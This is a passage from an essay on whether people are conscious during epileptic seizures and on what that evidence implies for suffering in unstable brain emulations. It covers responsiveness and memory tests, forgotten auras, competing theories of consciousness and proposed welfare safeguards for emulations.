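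If this is right, studies that treat unresponsive patients as unconscious have sometimes measured unresponsiveness instead of unconsciousness. It would also weaken the case for treating frontal slow waves as a sign that experience has ended. But the result comes from 15 reports by seven patients, in a conference abstract co-authored by Tononi. The unconscious group would also have included any patients who had been conscious but forgot.

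The evidence on synchrony is mixed as well. Juan and colleagues found that tonic-clonic seizures spread to more of the brain than focal seizures, but reached regions less simultaneously. They argue that this casts doubt on excess synchrony as the cause of unconsciousness. However, they counted regions as asynchronous when the seizure reached them more than a second apart, and two regions can join a seizure several seconds apart and then fire in the same rhythm. In the same recordings, very fast activity peaked at nearly the same time in many regions, so the study is not strong evidence against the synchrony account.

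Stimulating the thalamus could distinguish the accounts more clearly. If the network inhibition account is right, restoring arousal should help restore consciousness even while the temporal lobe is still seizing. If the synchrony account is right, it should help only if it also breaks up the excessive coordination between regions. Testing this would require measuring both synchrony and slow waves as the patient recovers.

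For now, loss of arousal better explains why many temporal lobe seizures abolish consciousness, while direct disruption of the cortex better explains why tonic-clonic seizures do. Absence seizures do not fit neatly into either group.

### Awareness during seizures on both sides

Involvement of both the cortex and the thalamus is not enough by itself to abolish consciousness. In the 139 seizures that spared consciousness in Guo and colleagues' study, participants kept pressing the button correctly despite discharges on both sides of the brain and changes in the thalamus. *Brain mechanisms of altered conscious states during epileptic seizures*, a 2009 review, states that people completely lose consciousness when epileptic activity involves both the cortex and deeper structures, as in tonic-clonic and absence seizures. The spared seizures are exceptions, so the activity must also be strong enough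 or affect particular circuits.

Convulsions on both sides of the body do not prove unconsciousness either. In 1997, Bell and colleagues described two people who felt pain during such convulsions. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and they don't refute network inhibition, excess synchrony or integrated information theory, because supporters of each could say that the seizure had spared the circuits needed for consciousness.

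Paralysis can be just as misleading. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* describes a patient who raised his right arm on command during a seizure but not his left. He indicated that he couldn't move it, and later remembered the whole episode. If the seizure had paralysed both sides and taken away his speech, he would have been unable to tell anyone that he was conscious. An emulation with runaway firing in the motor areas of both hemispheres could also be conscious but unable to report it.

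## Can a person be conscious during a seizure and forget it?

The patient who could raise only one arm remembered his seizure, so he could explain afterwards what had happened. If a seizure stops a person from responding and from forming memories, they will have nothing to report later, just like someone who was unconscious.

Beniczky and colleagues note that recall is often difficult or impossible to test in children under about four or five, so doctors have to rely on responsiveness alone.

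Even both tests together could miss an experience. *Consciousness in Non-Epileptic Attack Disorder* (Reuber and Kurthen, 2011) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which means that a state feels like something, from access consciousness, which means being able to use certain higher mental processes. People need those processes to answer a question or describe a memory. If a seizure disabled those processes but left some phenomenal consciousness, the person could be in pain and still fail both tests.

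### Testing people during a seizure

Most early studies of consciousness in epilepsy relied on old records and used no standard test. In *Impaired consciousness in epilepsy investigated by a prospective responsiveness in epilepsy scale*, Yang, Shklyar and colleagues tried out a fixed procedure on 52 patients during continuous video and EEG recording. The examiner starts with questions and commands, then switches to simpler checks of sensation and movement if the patient can't manage them. Testing continues after the seizure and includes a memory test. In 1,420 hours, the researchers recorded 59 seizures in 18 of the patients.

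Patients responded worst during and after tonic-clonic seizures. Focal seizures impaired responses less, and auras and subclinical seizures hardly impaired them. When patients responded very poorly during a seizure, they also tended to remember little and take a long time to recover.

A large seizure can separately disrupt the circuits for responding and the circuits for memory, so a patient could fail both tests even if some experience continued. The second failure therefore adds less evidence that the patient was unconscious than it would if the two failures were independent.

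The original scale was also awkward to use, and examiners made about two errors per seizure. Bauerschmidt, Koshkelashvili and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective assessment of ictal behavior using the revised Responsiveness in Epilepsy Scale*, reduced this to about one error per four seizures. Their version includes non-verbal items, which help when a patient has lost only language. Scores for focal seizures fell into two clusters, matching the older division between seizures that impair consciousness and those that spare it.

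A more recent test runs on a smartwatch. *Automatic responsiveness testing in epilepsy with wearable technology* describes 18 prompts covering movement, language and memory, which the researchers used in 39 seizures. Separate prompts can show that a patient has lost one ability and kept another. But if the patient responds to none of them, the test can't show whether the patient is experiencing anything.

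### Asking people afterwards

In *Measuring the level and content of consciousness during epileptic seizures*, Cavanna, Mula and colleagues (2008) asked patients what they had experienced. Their Ictal Consciousness Inventory has 20 questions drawn from patient interviews, earlier research and expert advice. They tested it on 110 patients at three clinics in northern Italy and judged it reliable and valid by the usual statistical standards.

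The inventory scores a person's general level of awareness separately from the contents of their experience. Someone who had a vivid hallucination but barely noticed the room could score low on level and high on content. A responsiveness test would probably detect only the low level of awareness.

The inventory depends on memory. In *Ictal consciousness in epilepsy and non-epileptic attack disorder*, 66 people with epilepsy and 29 with non-epileptic attacks filled it in once for each witnessed seizure they recalled, so the responses don't cover seizures they had completely forgotten.

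Patients should remember more of a seizure if they are asked about it sooner. Johanson, Valli and colleagues collected 262 descriptions from 40 patients immediately after their focal seizures (*Content analysis of subjective experiences in partial epileptic seizures*, 2008). The patients mostly described bodily and other sensations, hallucinations, and thinking. Most of the experiences were bizarre and distorted, yet the patients could still behave appropriately. The descriptions also cover the period just after the seizure, so some of the strange experiences may have occurred during recovery.

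A second paper, *Alterations in the contents of consciousness in partial epileptic seizures* (Johanson, Valli and colleagues, 2008), compared seizures with ordinary experience using a standard questionnaire. Patients reported changes on most of its dimensions, but each patient's seizures felt similar to one another. This consistency makes it less likely that the patients made up their answers.

None of this gives the most useful figure, the share of unresponsive patients who later describe an experience. *Out-of-body experiences associated with seizures* comes closest, with interviews of 100 patients. Of these, 55 recalled some experience connected with their seizures, and 30 of the 55 had it during the seizure itself. But the sample included people who had kept responding, so the share among unresponsive patients could well be lower. The other 45 presumably include both people who felt nothing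 and people who forgot what they felt.

The experiences people do recall can be very odd. The same paper cites an earlier survey in which nine of 158 patients had felt they were outside their bodies during or after a seizure, and one had seen their own double.

Interviews can also produce false reports of experience. Fornari Caprara and colleagues warn that patients may misunderstand closed questions or say yes to please the doctor.

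In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, a study of anaesthesia and sleep, researchers woke volunteers from an unresponsive state and asked whether they had been dreaming. They distinguished people who recalled nothing from people who gave "white reports", meaning they had a strong impression of having experienced something but couldn't describe it. A patient who says "something happened, but I've lost it" after a seizure has likewise given better evidence of experience than one who says "nothing". Answers to a yes-or-no question about symptoms wouldn't show this difference.

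### Forgotten auras

Auras offer a more direct check, because researchers can sometimes establish that one occurred and then see whether the patient remembers it. *Amnesia of the Epileptic Aura* (Schutz, 1995) reports on 108 video-recorded seizures with auras in 23 patients. The worse the seizure, the less likely the patient was to remember the aura. Patients remembered 97% of auras when the EEG did not change during the aura, 94% when it changed on one side of the brain, and 73% when it changed on both sides.

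Three patients never remembered the auras that came before their tonic-clonic seizures. Three had only a temporary gap in memory, so a doctor who asked too early would have recorded no experience, even though the patient could describe one later. In each group, two of the three had epilepsy in both temporal lobes.

These figures allow a rough calculation of what a patient's silence is worth. Let $p$ be the chance that the patient had an experience, as estimated before anyone asks, and let $f$ be the chance that a person who had one would fail to report it. If people who felt nothing never claim otherwise, the chance that a silent patient nevertheless had an experience is

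$$\frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)}$$

If the odds are even before the patient is asked, $p$ is 0.5. If patients forget 6% of experiences, as with the one-sided auras, the chance that a patient who reports nothing had an experience is about 6%. If they forget 27%, the rate for auras with changes on both sides, the chance is 21%. If a seizure wiped out 95% of memories, the chance would still be 49%, so asking the patient would have been of little use.

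The rates come from a small group and apply to auras, which come before the worst of the seizure. Memory for what happens later is probably poorer. A patient's failure to report any experience is therefore the weakest evidence of unconsciousness in the most severe seizures, which are also the ones where unconsciousness seems most obvious.

### Seizures that affect only memory

Kawaguchi, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Pure amnestic seizure*, searched the records of 401 patients with electrodes inside their skulls and found three whose seizures affected only memory. When staff examined them thoroughly during the seizures, the patients talked and behaved normally, but afterwards they remembered nothing of what had happened. The seizure discharge stayed almost entirely within the inner temporal lobes, and the amnesia began when fast activity had spread to the lobes on both sides.

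This is about the best evidence available that a person can be conscious during a seizure and forget it. The three patients were talking, and conversation is the main evidence anyone has that other people are conscious, although they could have talked without experiencing anything. The location of the seizures also supports this, since permanent damage to both inner temporal lobes causes lasting amnesia but leaves people awake and talking.

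Similar attacks occur outside hospitals in transient epileptic amnesia, a form of temporal lobe epilepsy that typically starts in middle or old age. *Classification of transient epileptic amnesia attacks* (Ukai, Ito and Watanabe, 2023) describes a man in his sixties who went to the barber with his wife one morning, met a close friend there and enjoyed the conversation. That afternoon he asked his wife, who had noticed nothing unusual, what he had done in the morning. Two years later he lost his memory of several hours in which he had driven alone to a gym, come home and eaten dinner.

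The man was awake and talking during these episodes, but nobody recorded his EEG, so a seizure may not have lasted for the whole memory gap. In *Epileptic amnesic syndrome* (1992), nine of 13 patients had amnesic attacks after their seizures and could perform complex actions during the attacks. Some of the experience that people with epilepsy forget may therefore come after the seizure.

Some patients notice during an episode that something is wrong. *Transient epileptic amnesia*, a German paper, describes a 47-year-old office worker who had two episodes in one morning while doctors were recording his EEG. During the first, the EEG showed a 40-second seizure over the right side of his brain, which he neither noticed nor remembered. During the second, it showed no seizure, but he texted his wife to ask where he was and what he was doing there. Five minutes later, he realized that he had had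 an attack.

The rate of such seizures depends on which patients are studied. It was under 1% among Kawaguchi and colleagues' surgical candidates. For people with transient epileptic amnesia, *The syndrome of transient epileptic amnesia* gives rates from 17% to 64% in different studies. All of these figures could be underestimates, because a seizure that nobody notices and the patient forgets will usually go unrecorded.

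### What silence shows in each kind of seizure

Among seizures, the tonic-clonic type gives the strongest reason to infer unconsciousness. The discharge disrupts both the cortex and the deeper structures that support arousal, so the brain systems that experience seems to need are barely working. The patient's silence adds little to this evidence. Cavanna and Ali (2011), in *Epilepsy*, describe both responsiveness and experience in generalized seizures as minimal.

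The inference is much weaker for the first seconds of such a seizure, when many people have an aura, and for the confused period afterwards. It also has exceptions. Bell and colleagues describe two patients who stayed conscious while both sides of their bodies convulsed, and review three earlier cases. They propose that the seizures stayed within the areas for movement and touch on both sides of the brain and didn't reach those for consciousness, language and memory. If such a seizure had also reached the memory areas, the patient might have felt the same pain but been unable to tell anyone about it. Doctors would then have counted it as an ordinary convulsion.

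Temporal lobe seizures with impaired consciousness are harder to judge. Low arousal suggests at least reduced experience, but many patients can still respond in some ways, and seizures in this part of the brain are the most likely to damage memory. A person who stares, fumbles and later recalls nothing could have been unconscious or had a confused experience they did not remember.

In an absence seizure, an examiner can test responses and memory within a few seconds of each other. *A machine‐learning approach for predicting impaired consciousness in absence epilepsy* describes a procedure in which the examiner speaks to the patient or shows them objects during the discharge, then asks what they remember as soon as it ends. A patient who failed to answer but later named the object must have taken it in. If the patient neither answered nor remembered, it is reasonable to guess that their experience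 lapsed, because recovery is too quick for confusion to explain the missing memory. However, the discharge could also have stopped the memory from forming.

When a seizure affects only speech, movement or memory, failing a test that requires the affected ability is hardly evidence of unconsciousness. *Consciousness as a useful concept in epilepsy classification* therefore proposes classifying seizures with isolated loss of language or memory as conscious, separately from those that lower the overall level of consciousness.

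### Does distress matter if nobody remembers it?

Suppose a seizure causes half a minute of terror and then erases the memory. The terror was just as bad as if the patient had remembered it, because forgetting it later can't change what already happened. The man who forgot his trip to the barber had also forgotten his daughter's wedding about 11 years earlier, but that is no reason to think he felt nothing at the wedding.

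Hardly anyone would be indifferent between an ordinary anaesthetic and a drug that left them paralysed and in agony but guaranteed that they would remember none of it, even if both drugs were equally safe and allowed equally good recoveries. People also take a baby's pain seriously, although the baby will not remember it as an adult.

Much of the harm done by a terrible experience can come afterwards. If a patient has 30 seconds of terror once a week, and remembering it causes an hour of dread before the next one, that adds up to 26 minutes of terror and 52 hours of dread over a year. Forgetting each seizure would spare the patient the dread, which could be a large part of the harm even if an hour of dread is much milder than an hour of terror.

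This is a good argument that forgotten distress is usually less bad overall, but it doesn't show that distress during the 26 minutes didn't matter. That would require suffering to matter only through its effects on the person's later life. Torturing someone in the last minute before death would then be harmless, which is very hard to believe.

Forgetting also does harm. People who can't remember their distress can't complain of it or ask for treatment, so it may go on for years. The memory gaps themselves can be upsetting, as the office worker's message to his wife suggests.

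An emulation could suffer a great deal of immediate harm without any lasting harm. If researchers restarted it from the same saved state 1,000 times and each run included 30 seconds of terror, the total would be more than eight hours. No run would remember the others, so there would be no dread or lasting injury, and someone who counted only lasting harm would have to say that nothing bad had happened.

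## What would decide the experience of an unstable emulation?

The total of eight hours of terror in that example is right only if each run contains terror. Nobody has an emulation to test, so we can only infer from patients whether that is true. Their seizures feel the way they do for several reasons, and an emulation may share only some of them. We therefore have to consider each reason separately when we apply the evidence from patients to an emulation.

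### Where the runaway begins

Where runaway activity occurs probably matters more than how many neurons it involves. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Yet people who lose nearly all of it don't complain of being less conscious. Runaway activity confined to an emulated cerebellum could involve 80% of the emulation's neurons and feel like very little, while activity in a small patch of the insula could feel like bliss or severe pain.

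Percentages from epilepsy clinics don't apply to emulations. About a fifth of Cao and colleagues' surgical patients had fear auras, but many human seizures start in the inner temporal lobe, where scarring is common and the amygdala is close by. Activity in a simulated network runs away wherever excitatory loops are too strong for the inhibition, and an error in the wiring data can create such a weak point almost anywhere. In the macaque model, it was in two frontal areas. We can guess what runaway activity in a particular place might feel like, but not how often unstable emulations would be afraid.

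An emulation can have ictal fear only if it includes circuits that produce fear. Judging by evidence from patients, copying the amygdala alone would probably not be enough, and an emulation without an amygdala might still panic. The seizure discharge would also need to reach whichever other areas turn it into a feeling, perhaps the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex.

### An arousal system that can't shut down

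The biggest gap in the analogy is how people lose consciousness. *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* reports that seizures alter consciousness in 60% to 80% of people with temporal lobe epilepsy. If network inhibition is the main cause, seizures alter consciousness by suppressing the arousal system.

Most cortical models have no arousal system. They replace it and the rest of the brain with random spikes, which a program generates at a rate the modeller chooses, so nothing that happens in the simulated cortex can reduce that rate. If that cortex is awake at all, it stays awake throughout the runaway activity. A discharge that would make a patient lose consciousness after a few seconds might leave the model conscious for as long as the discharge lasted.

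A cortex without an arousal system might still be conscious if something else supplies the right kind of input. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* describes a simulation of conscious access in which the modellers first put the network into a suitable state of vigilance, then tested how it reacted to stimuli. By that standard, a steady stream of random spikes might adequately replace the arousal system in a healthy network, but it would be a poor substitute during a seizure.

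Excessively uniform activity could abolish experience even without an arousal system. According to *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, frontal and parietal metabolism rises during the stiffening phase of a tonic-clonic seizure but falls during absence seizures that impair consciousness. The missing arousal system therefore matters most when runaway activity stays local, because runaway activity across the whole cortex could end experience directly.

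### How long activity stays between normal and saturated

An emulation might have seizure-like experiences only while its activity is abnormal but still organized. If the firing rate grows by a fraction $r$ every 5 milliseconds, the time it needs to climb from 5 to 500 spikes per second is

$$T = 5\ \text{ms} \times \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(1+r)}$$

If activity grows by 10% per step, the climb lasts about a quarter of a second. At 1.2% per step, it lasts about two seconds. A climb lasting a minute would need growth of only 0.04% per step. A modeller would be very unlikely to choose that value by accident, so a minute-long seizure probably needs slow processes that hold activity at an intermediate level.

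We can compare these times with estimates of how long an experience takes. Tononi and Koch suggest that each experience spans about a tenth of a second. Supporters of global workspace theory give a longer figure for becoming conscious of something new. *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, a comparison of theories of consciousness, says the necessary brain activity starts roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. Neither figure comes from seizures, but a quarter of a second seems long enough to interrupt an experience, though barely long enough for a new one to begin.

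### Whether the model gets tired

Fatigue helps end seizures, but adding it to a model could make the model's experience worse. In a network without slow processes, a wiring error may cause activity to saturate almost at once, ending any experience the network had. If the model includes chloride build-up and slow potassium currents, the same error might instead produce a seizure that lasts a minute, spreads slowly and passes through a conscious stage. The more realistic model would at least have a good chance of recovering.

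The three hypothetical models below differ on all of these conditions. Nobody has built the second or third, and nobody has tested whether a model like the first can feel anything.

| | Cortex-only model | Fear-circuit model | Bursting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parts included** | Cortex | Whole brain | Whole brain |
| **Where the runaway begins** | Two frontal areas | Amygdala and connected frontal areas | Varies from burst to burst |
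| **How far it spreads** | Everywhere | Stays in the fear circuits | Several areas, then dies down |
| **Arousal system** | None, fixed random input | Included | Included |
| **Time before saturation** | A quarter of a second | Never saturates | Never saturates |
| **Fatigue** | None | Ends the discharge after a minute | Ends each burst after two seconds |

### What a workspace theorist would look for

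Global workspace theory ties consciousness to sharing information among specialized systems. The change from unconscious processing to conscious access is called ignition. In *The Ignition Index* (2026), a paper about language models that draws on the brain research, the probability of ignition for a stimulus of strength $s$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s - s_0)}}$$

where $s_0$ is the threshold and $\beta$ sets how abrupt the change is. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If $\beta$ is 20, raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability from 12% to 88%. If $\beta$ is 2, the same increase raises it only from 45% to 55%. The theory predicts a steep curve, and the paper cites an EEG experiment that found one in people, with no intermediate states.

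Besides this formula, *The Ignition Index* requires competition through inhibition and a limit on how much the workspace can hold. By the formula alone, a runaway would look like the surest possible ignition, since no activity is stronger than that of a saturated network. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) quotes a definition in which a subset of workspace neurons represents the current content while the rest are inhibited. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* notes that the term ignition "does not imply that the entire network becomes uncontrollably active".

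A runaway and an ignition both depend on feedback that amplifies activity, but an ignition selects one pattern and suppresses its rivals. A workspace theorist would therefore ask whether any pattern is still selected during a runaway. If one is, the theorist has no special reason to dismiss the experience just because it occurs in a computer, since the theory concerns what a system does with information, and most of its supporters can accept that a program might do the same thing.

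### Why an integrated information theorist would deny it

Tononi and Koch disagree with that last step, because in integrated information theory experience depends on the physical machine, not the program it runs. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. They suspect that the computer's physical circuits would break up into many tiny systems, each with almost no integrated information, operating at the speed of the computer's clock. On their view the computer would experience "next to nothing", however faithful the simulation.

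In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to pairs of very simple systems made of on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer that simulated the other exactly. Under the theory, the two could do all the same things and still differ in experience, whatever function the simulated system performed.

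This conclusion depends on accepting the theory, which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism. Even the theory's own rules leave room for argument. They require a search through every way of dividing a system into parts to find the one with the most integrated information, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has asked why a conventional computer should fail that search. Part of the answer is that the theory counts every cause and effect a physical part could have, even if the part is currently inactive, and these are arranged very differently in a computer than in a brain.

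The theory denies consciousness to conventional computers, but not to all silicon hardware. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that an artificial brain would be conscious in the way people are if its physical causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain. In a talk, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test*, Koch said that human-level consciousness requires neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose physical circuits are organized like neurons. On this theory, runaway activity that was harmless on a conventional computer could become harmful if the emulation's owner moved the same simulated neurons onto such a chip.

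For that kind of hardware, the theory's account of saturation rests on a distinction Tononi and Koch draw between silent neurons and neurons that have been switched off. Silent neurons still contribute to experience because they could have responded, so a nearly silent cortex might be conscious. Switched-off neurons contribute nothing, because their inputs no longer make any difference. A neuron close to its maximum rate is more like a switched-off one, because changes in its input hardly affect its firing. If this comparison is right, experience would shrink as more neurons approached their maximum rate, even though they had never been more active.

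### Why someone who ties feeling to living bodies would deny it

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them are. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that simulating something usually fails to produce it: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." Simulating a brain would be guaranteed to produce consciousness only if consciousness were a kind of computation, which he doubts.

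Seth's account of emotion matters most here. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, mainly to control it. On his account, emotions feel good or bad because they help keep us alive, whereas vision helps us find out what is there. Living neurons also maintain themselves, and he cites evidence that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging molecules. A simulated neuron, however, can fire 500 times a second for a week without any danger to itself.

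One might object that a simulated storm would feel wet to someone inside the simulation. Seth replies that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is what the objection needs to prove. He applies the same reasoning to virtual bodies, which should do as well as real ones if computation is enough and won't help if it isn't.

Seth admits that his case is not conclusive and may be entirely wrong. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. On a milder view, computation can produce experience, but emotion needs a real or simulated body to regulate. The details of an emulation matter much more on this view than on Seth's.

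### A cortex that saturates in a quarter of a second

This model resembles the unrepaired macaque cortex. Before it becomes unstable, its experience would be meagre at best, because it receives only random spikes and no images. According to Schmidt and colleagues, activity in the stable version travels down from higher to lower visual areas, as it seems to when people imagine a scene. A workspace theorist might allow some faint imagery, but this similarity is weak evidence for it.

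Then the firing rate climbs. Ignition usually takes 300 milliseconds, partly because signals have to travel from the eyes to the front of the brain. The runaway activity starts near the front, so ignition might come sooner. But within about a tenth of a second, the activity also spreads to the neurons that should be silent. A workspace theorist would probably conclude that any existing experience stops and no new one replaces it.

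According to integrated information theory, the computer would experience almost nothing before, during or after the runaway. On neuromorphic hardware, the rise in activity would last long enough for two or three experiences of a tenth of a second each, probably each poorer than the last. There would then be almost no experience while the chip stayed saturated.

Someone who ties feeling to living bodies would deny that this model feels anything. The model has no heart, breath or temperature to regulate, so even on the milder view it is hard to see how its state could feel good or bad.

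All three theories imply that there would be no terror here, and the clinical evidence supports this. Agreement between such different theories is some reassurance, but the conclusion is still an inference, and it would not cover a slower runaway discharge in the same model. Because the model has no arousal system to shut down, a discharge that circled within a few visual areas for a minute could leave the rest of the cortex as conscious as it was before.

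### A minute of discharge in the fear circuits

The whole-brain model is much closer to a real patient. Its amygdala and the connected frontal areas discharge for a minute while the rest of the brain works more or less normally.

*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists three conditions for something a person sees to become conscious. Neurons have to represent it explicitly, the representation has to be strong enough and last long enough, and it has to ignite a self-sustaining state across much of the brain. We can extend these conditions from vision to fear. Ignition needs far less than a minute. The anterior cingulate cortex, which was involved in some of the frightening human seizures, also belongs to the network that workspace theory treats as the workspace. If the emulation's fear circuits represented danger and stayed connected to the workspace, a workspace theorist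 should expect it to feel terror and perhaps to ask for help.

The terror might also block out other experiences. *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* (2017) explains that once one stimulus has ignited the workspace, others can't enter it for a short time. A discharge that kept re-igniting the same pattern could leave the emulation little chance to think about anything but danger.

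The arousal system could make a large difference to how long the experience lasts. In a patient, the seizure might excite neurons that suppress arousal, and the person could lose consciousness partway through. If a patient lost consciousness 20 seconds into a terrifying 60-second seizure, an emulation that copied those pathways correctly would also have 20 seconds of terror. An otherwise identical emulation with a fixed stream of random spikes in place of its arousal system would have 60 seconds of terror. Its builders could easily miss the difference, because both versions might behave identically when no seizure was occurring.

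On a conventional computer, the integrated information theorist would again say that the emulation experienced almost nothing, even if it screamed. On neuromorphic hardware, the emulation should remain conscious, because most of its cortex would still have varied activity. Tononi and Koch think that loops running out of the cortex and back influence experience without being part of it, so the amygdala's discharge would matter through its effects on the cortex. The theory specifies in principle whether the resulting state is fear, but nobody can do the calculation for a realistic brain.

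Seth would say that a simulated discharge isn't frightening, for the same reason that a simulated storm isn't wet. On the milder view, a lot depends on whether the emulation has a simulated body. If a discharge made a simulated heart pound, the heart would send alarming signals back to the brain, which could strengthen the fear. Something similar may explain why only one of the twins given isoproterenol panicked.

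*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, an online essay that assumes functionalism, argues that an emulation needs only the computations that produce mental states, not bodily processes. Evidence from patients gives this some support, since a seizure can cause pain in a healthy arm. A copied adult brain would already have circuits shaped by a body. A brain that had developed in software without a body is a harder case, and no patient resembles it.

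In a comment on the same essay, a reader suggests that an emulation that knew it was an emulation should expect its pain to serve no protective purpose. That knowledge might not help much during the discharge. The man whose amygdala the Emory researchers stimulated knew he was in no danger but still found the feeling terrifying.

The theories disagree more about this model than about the saturating cortex, and the disagreement has little to do with epilepsy. A functionalist would see terror as a serious possibility given the clinical evidence, but for Seth or Tononi, that evidence describes what would happen in a brain and has no bearing on a conventional computer. *Replication Ethics* argues more generally that a working emulation isn't necessarily conscious unless functionalism is true.

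### A network that keeps bursting

A model can also stay close to instability for hours. The repaired macaque model did something like this at its most realistic setting. If a whole-brain model had a two-second burst every ten seconds, it would have 360 bursts in an hour, totaling 12 minutes, and would spend the other 48 minutes in something like normal activity.

Those 48 minutes matter because the model may be conscious between bursts. *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* argues that conscious access fits a brain near criticality, the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads everywhere. If so, a network near instability might ignite easily and be capable of experience. A model slightly too close to the boundary could keep much of that ability but lose control of it every few seconds.

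A workspace theorist would expect the content of each burst to depend on how selective it was. A burst that activated one pattern and suppressed the rest might be an unprompted experience, such as a voice, a remembered room or a moment of dread. A burst that recruited most of the workspace would interrupt whatever the emulation was thinking. The emulation would repeatedly cross the upper limit on coherence that Bartolomei and Naccache propose. If it could form memories, it might notice the gaps and learn to dread the next one.

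An integrated information theorist could suggest a test already used in people, in which researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and measure how complex the brain's electrical response is. Tononi and Koch report that the response is complex in conscious people but local or stereotyped in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The test would be much easier in a simulation, because a modeller could add a pulse to one of two identical runs, much as Pronold and colleagues added a single spike. The response would probably be complex between bursts and simpler during the larger ones.

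The test would give the same result whether the program ran on a laptop or on neuromorphic chips. The theorist would accept that result as evidence of consciousness in the chips, but dismiss it on the laptop as merely a fact about a simulated brain. We could use the test to learn when experience would stop if the model had any, but not whether it had any.

In a living brain, repeated bursts would strain the tissue, so Seth could say that something was at stake for each cell. A program has no cells to protect, so he would expect it to feel nothing. On the milder view, the bursts could affect experience through a simulated body. If one burst in ten reached the fear circuits and made the simulated heart race, the emulation would have 36 alarms an hour, less than two minutes apart on average, without the time to recover that a person with panic disorder has between attacks.

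This is the most speculative of the three inferences. No patient has bursts that regular in so many places, and a real brain would probably change its connections or run short of energy within hours.

### Ten thousand tuning runs

So far each model has run once. A builder who is looking for the right connection strengths may run a model thousands of times and discard every version that becomes unstable. If 10,000 runs each contain 2 simulated seconds of activity before saturation, the total is

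10,000 × 2 seconds = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

If the firing rate grows tenfold each second, from 5 to 500 spikes per second, it spends the first second between 5 and 50, a range that could pass for activity in a busy but healthy cortex. Only the second half of each run would look much like a seizure, for a total of about 2.8 hours.

These are hours of simulated time. The macaque model needed about 12 minutes of computing for each simulated second, and at that speed the runs would take 167 days. A functionalist would normally count the 5.6 simulated hours rather than the 167 days, because slowing every step of a computation equally doesn't change how the simulated neurons affect one another, and so the emulation couldn't detect the slowdown from the inside.

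The length of each run affects whether an experience can form, as well as the total time. If each of the 10,000 runs saturated in a quarter of a second, the total would be 42 minutes, but a workspace theorist might say that no run lasted long enough for a new experience to form and that the true total is zero. Two seconds is long enough for several ignitions, so the multiplication makes sense if the model can have experiences at all. With a minute of terror per run, the total would be almost seven days.

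The total suffering could matter even if each emulation runs only briefly. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues that tormenting one emulation after another for a few minutes each would still be wrong. Tuning differs in that nobody intends harm, and most builders would never look closely at the failed runs.

An integrated information theorist would put the total at almost zero on a conventional computer, and Seth would expect none. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that models of this kind can feel anything. All 10,000 runs share the same kind of model and the same kind of computer, so the likely outcomes are a 99% chance of no experience and a 1% chance of 5.6 hours in total. Someone unsure who is right could average these to get 200 seconds, but that figure obscures the possibility of a much larger total. More runs would make the bad outcome longer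 without changing the 1% chance.

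## How could researchers reduce the risk?

The builder in that example can reduce both the number of unstable runs and the length of each one without first settling whether the model feels anything. Philosophers have also proposed broader rules for the treatment of emulations. Most of these rules are about pain or mistreatment, so a modeller would need to adapt them somewhat before applying them to runaway firing.

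### Treating an emulation like the animal

Sandberg's principle of analogy starts from the assumption, quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, that any emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system". Researchers should treat the system accordingly unless they have evidence against the assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives examples of such evidence, the simplest being electrical activity that doesn't look like the real animal's. If an emulation had the counterpart of an epileptic seizure, he says, "we might also conclude there is likely no consciousness", but he finds this case closer to something worrying.

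Sandberg's conclusion is reasonable for a tonic-clonic seizure but too quick for a focal one. If an emulated rat has a discharge confined to its amygdala, its brain is doing what an epileptic rat's brain does, and by his own principle it deserves the same care as that rat. The conclusion works better for a network stuck near saturation, which doesn't resemble any living animal's brain.

Sandberg also suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers. These could work better than real ones, he told Ars Technica: "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." That would help if somebody pinched a simulated tail, but it might not help during a seizure, which can cause pain without any signal from the body, as it did in the man whose healthy arm hurt. A temporary increase in inhibition throughout the emulation, like the effect of a large dose of a benzodiazepine, would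 be a better remedy for runaway firing. The increase could be larger than a doctor would risk in a patient, whose breathing might stop.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Philosophers have designed a stricter strategy, called Access, Monitor, Prevent, for digital minds in general. Under it, builders may create an advanced digital mind only if they can know what its experiences are like. They must then monitor its internal states and prevent any that accompany suffering in humans.

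The claim to know what a digital mind experiences rests on a thought experiment from David Chalmers. Surgeons gradually replace the neurons of someone looking at a red apple with silicon chips, each of which does exactly what its neuron did. If the finished silicon brain saw green, the colour would have to change between two neighbouring stages that differ in at most a tenth of the brain. Switching between those stages would make the apple flicker between red and green, but the person would still insist that nothing had changed, because the chips do everything the neurons did. A rational person would be unlikely to miss such a large change, so the silicon brain probably has much the same experience as the original.

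This argument is much weaker for a brain in a seizure. Someone who doesn't realize they are having a seizure might well miss a large change in experience. The strategy therefore compares digital minds only with people whose brains are working normally. Its designers consider including others if we have some access to their experiences. That might include people who can describe their auras, but not people who stop responding and remember nothing.

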